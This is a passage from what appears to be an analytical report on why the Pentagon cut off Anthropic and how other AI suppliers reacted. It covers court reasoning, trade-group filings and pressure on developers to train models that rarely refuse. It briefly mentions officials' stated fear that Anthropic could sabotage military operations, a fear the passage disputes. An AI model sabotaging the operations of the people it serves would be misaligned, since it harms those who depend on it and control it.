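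Caution explains the rest much less well. The agency that supervises the big American mortgage companies stopped using Claude because of the president's order, although it runs no military operations that Anthropic could have disrupted. The Army would also have been no safer if its boot maker had changed payroll software. Officials sent Anthropic a new draft contract two days after describing the danger of sabotage, which they would hardly have done if they had feared it.

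The other main reading is that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. According to an analysis in Just Security, Hegseth had clearly exceeded both statutes. Lin agreed about the older statute, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument about the newer one.

Both courts tried to determine the Pentagon's motive by looking at what it had previously tolerated. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept buying from it and had kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay (Reason). Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a clearance. Because the Pentagon had tolerated both the speech and the restrictions, neither alone can explain why it acted when it did.

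Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use was new in early 2026, and so was the newspaper coverage of Anthropic's refusal. The refusal probably led the Pentagon to exclude the company, but the public quarrel is probably the better explanation of why officials went so much further than a break required. Michael listed the quarrel among his reasons, and Hegseth's post was largely about Anthropic's attitude.

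A cleaner test would need a developer that had refused the same term privately, but no such case is public. Slight evidence comes from the opposite case, in which people took Anthropic's side publicly. Employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in court in March, and the Pentagon still announced agreements with both companies in May. However, the employees were acting for themselves, and their employers had accepted the terms.

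Lin's phrase about a public example also fits a warning to other suppliers. Officials could have told Anthropic privately that its contract was over, but they chose two posts that millions of people could read. It is easier to find out how the audience reacted than what the officials intended.

### Whether other suppliers changed their behaviour

Companies that buy from Anthropic were clearly affected. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court in the spring that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. These groups supported Anthropic, but their account agrees with what its customers and partners did. In April Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, complained of "substantial business uncertainty", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic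 in latest round of its AI battle*.

The evidence about rival developers is weaker. They accepted the Pentagon's terms after the break, but Hegseth had demanded those terms of every supplier since January, and the work was attractive anyway. A company that signed in May may have done so out of fear or because it had no objection. OpenAI does not seem to have acted out of fear, since it went back to the Pentagon within days and obtained a stronger limit on domestic surveillance.

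Companies were more careful about what they said in their own names. The appeals opinion lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, including some from civil-liberties groups, former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians. No rival frontier developer or large cloud company filed one there under its own name. Their absence is only weak evidence of intimidation, because competitors have commercial reasons to stay out of a rival's lawsuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

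The most important effect would be developers deciding not to propose restrictions, which would also be the hardest to see because it leaves no public trace. Any evidence of it would probably be in the models. The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, trained refusals can now count against a supplier even when its contract allows every lawful use, so OpenAI has a new legal reason to agree.
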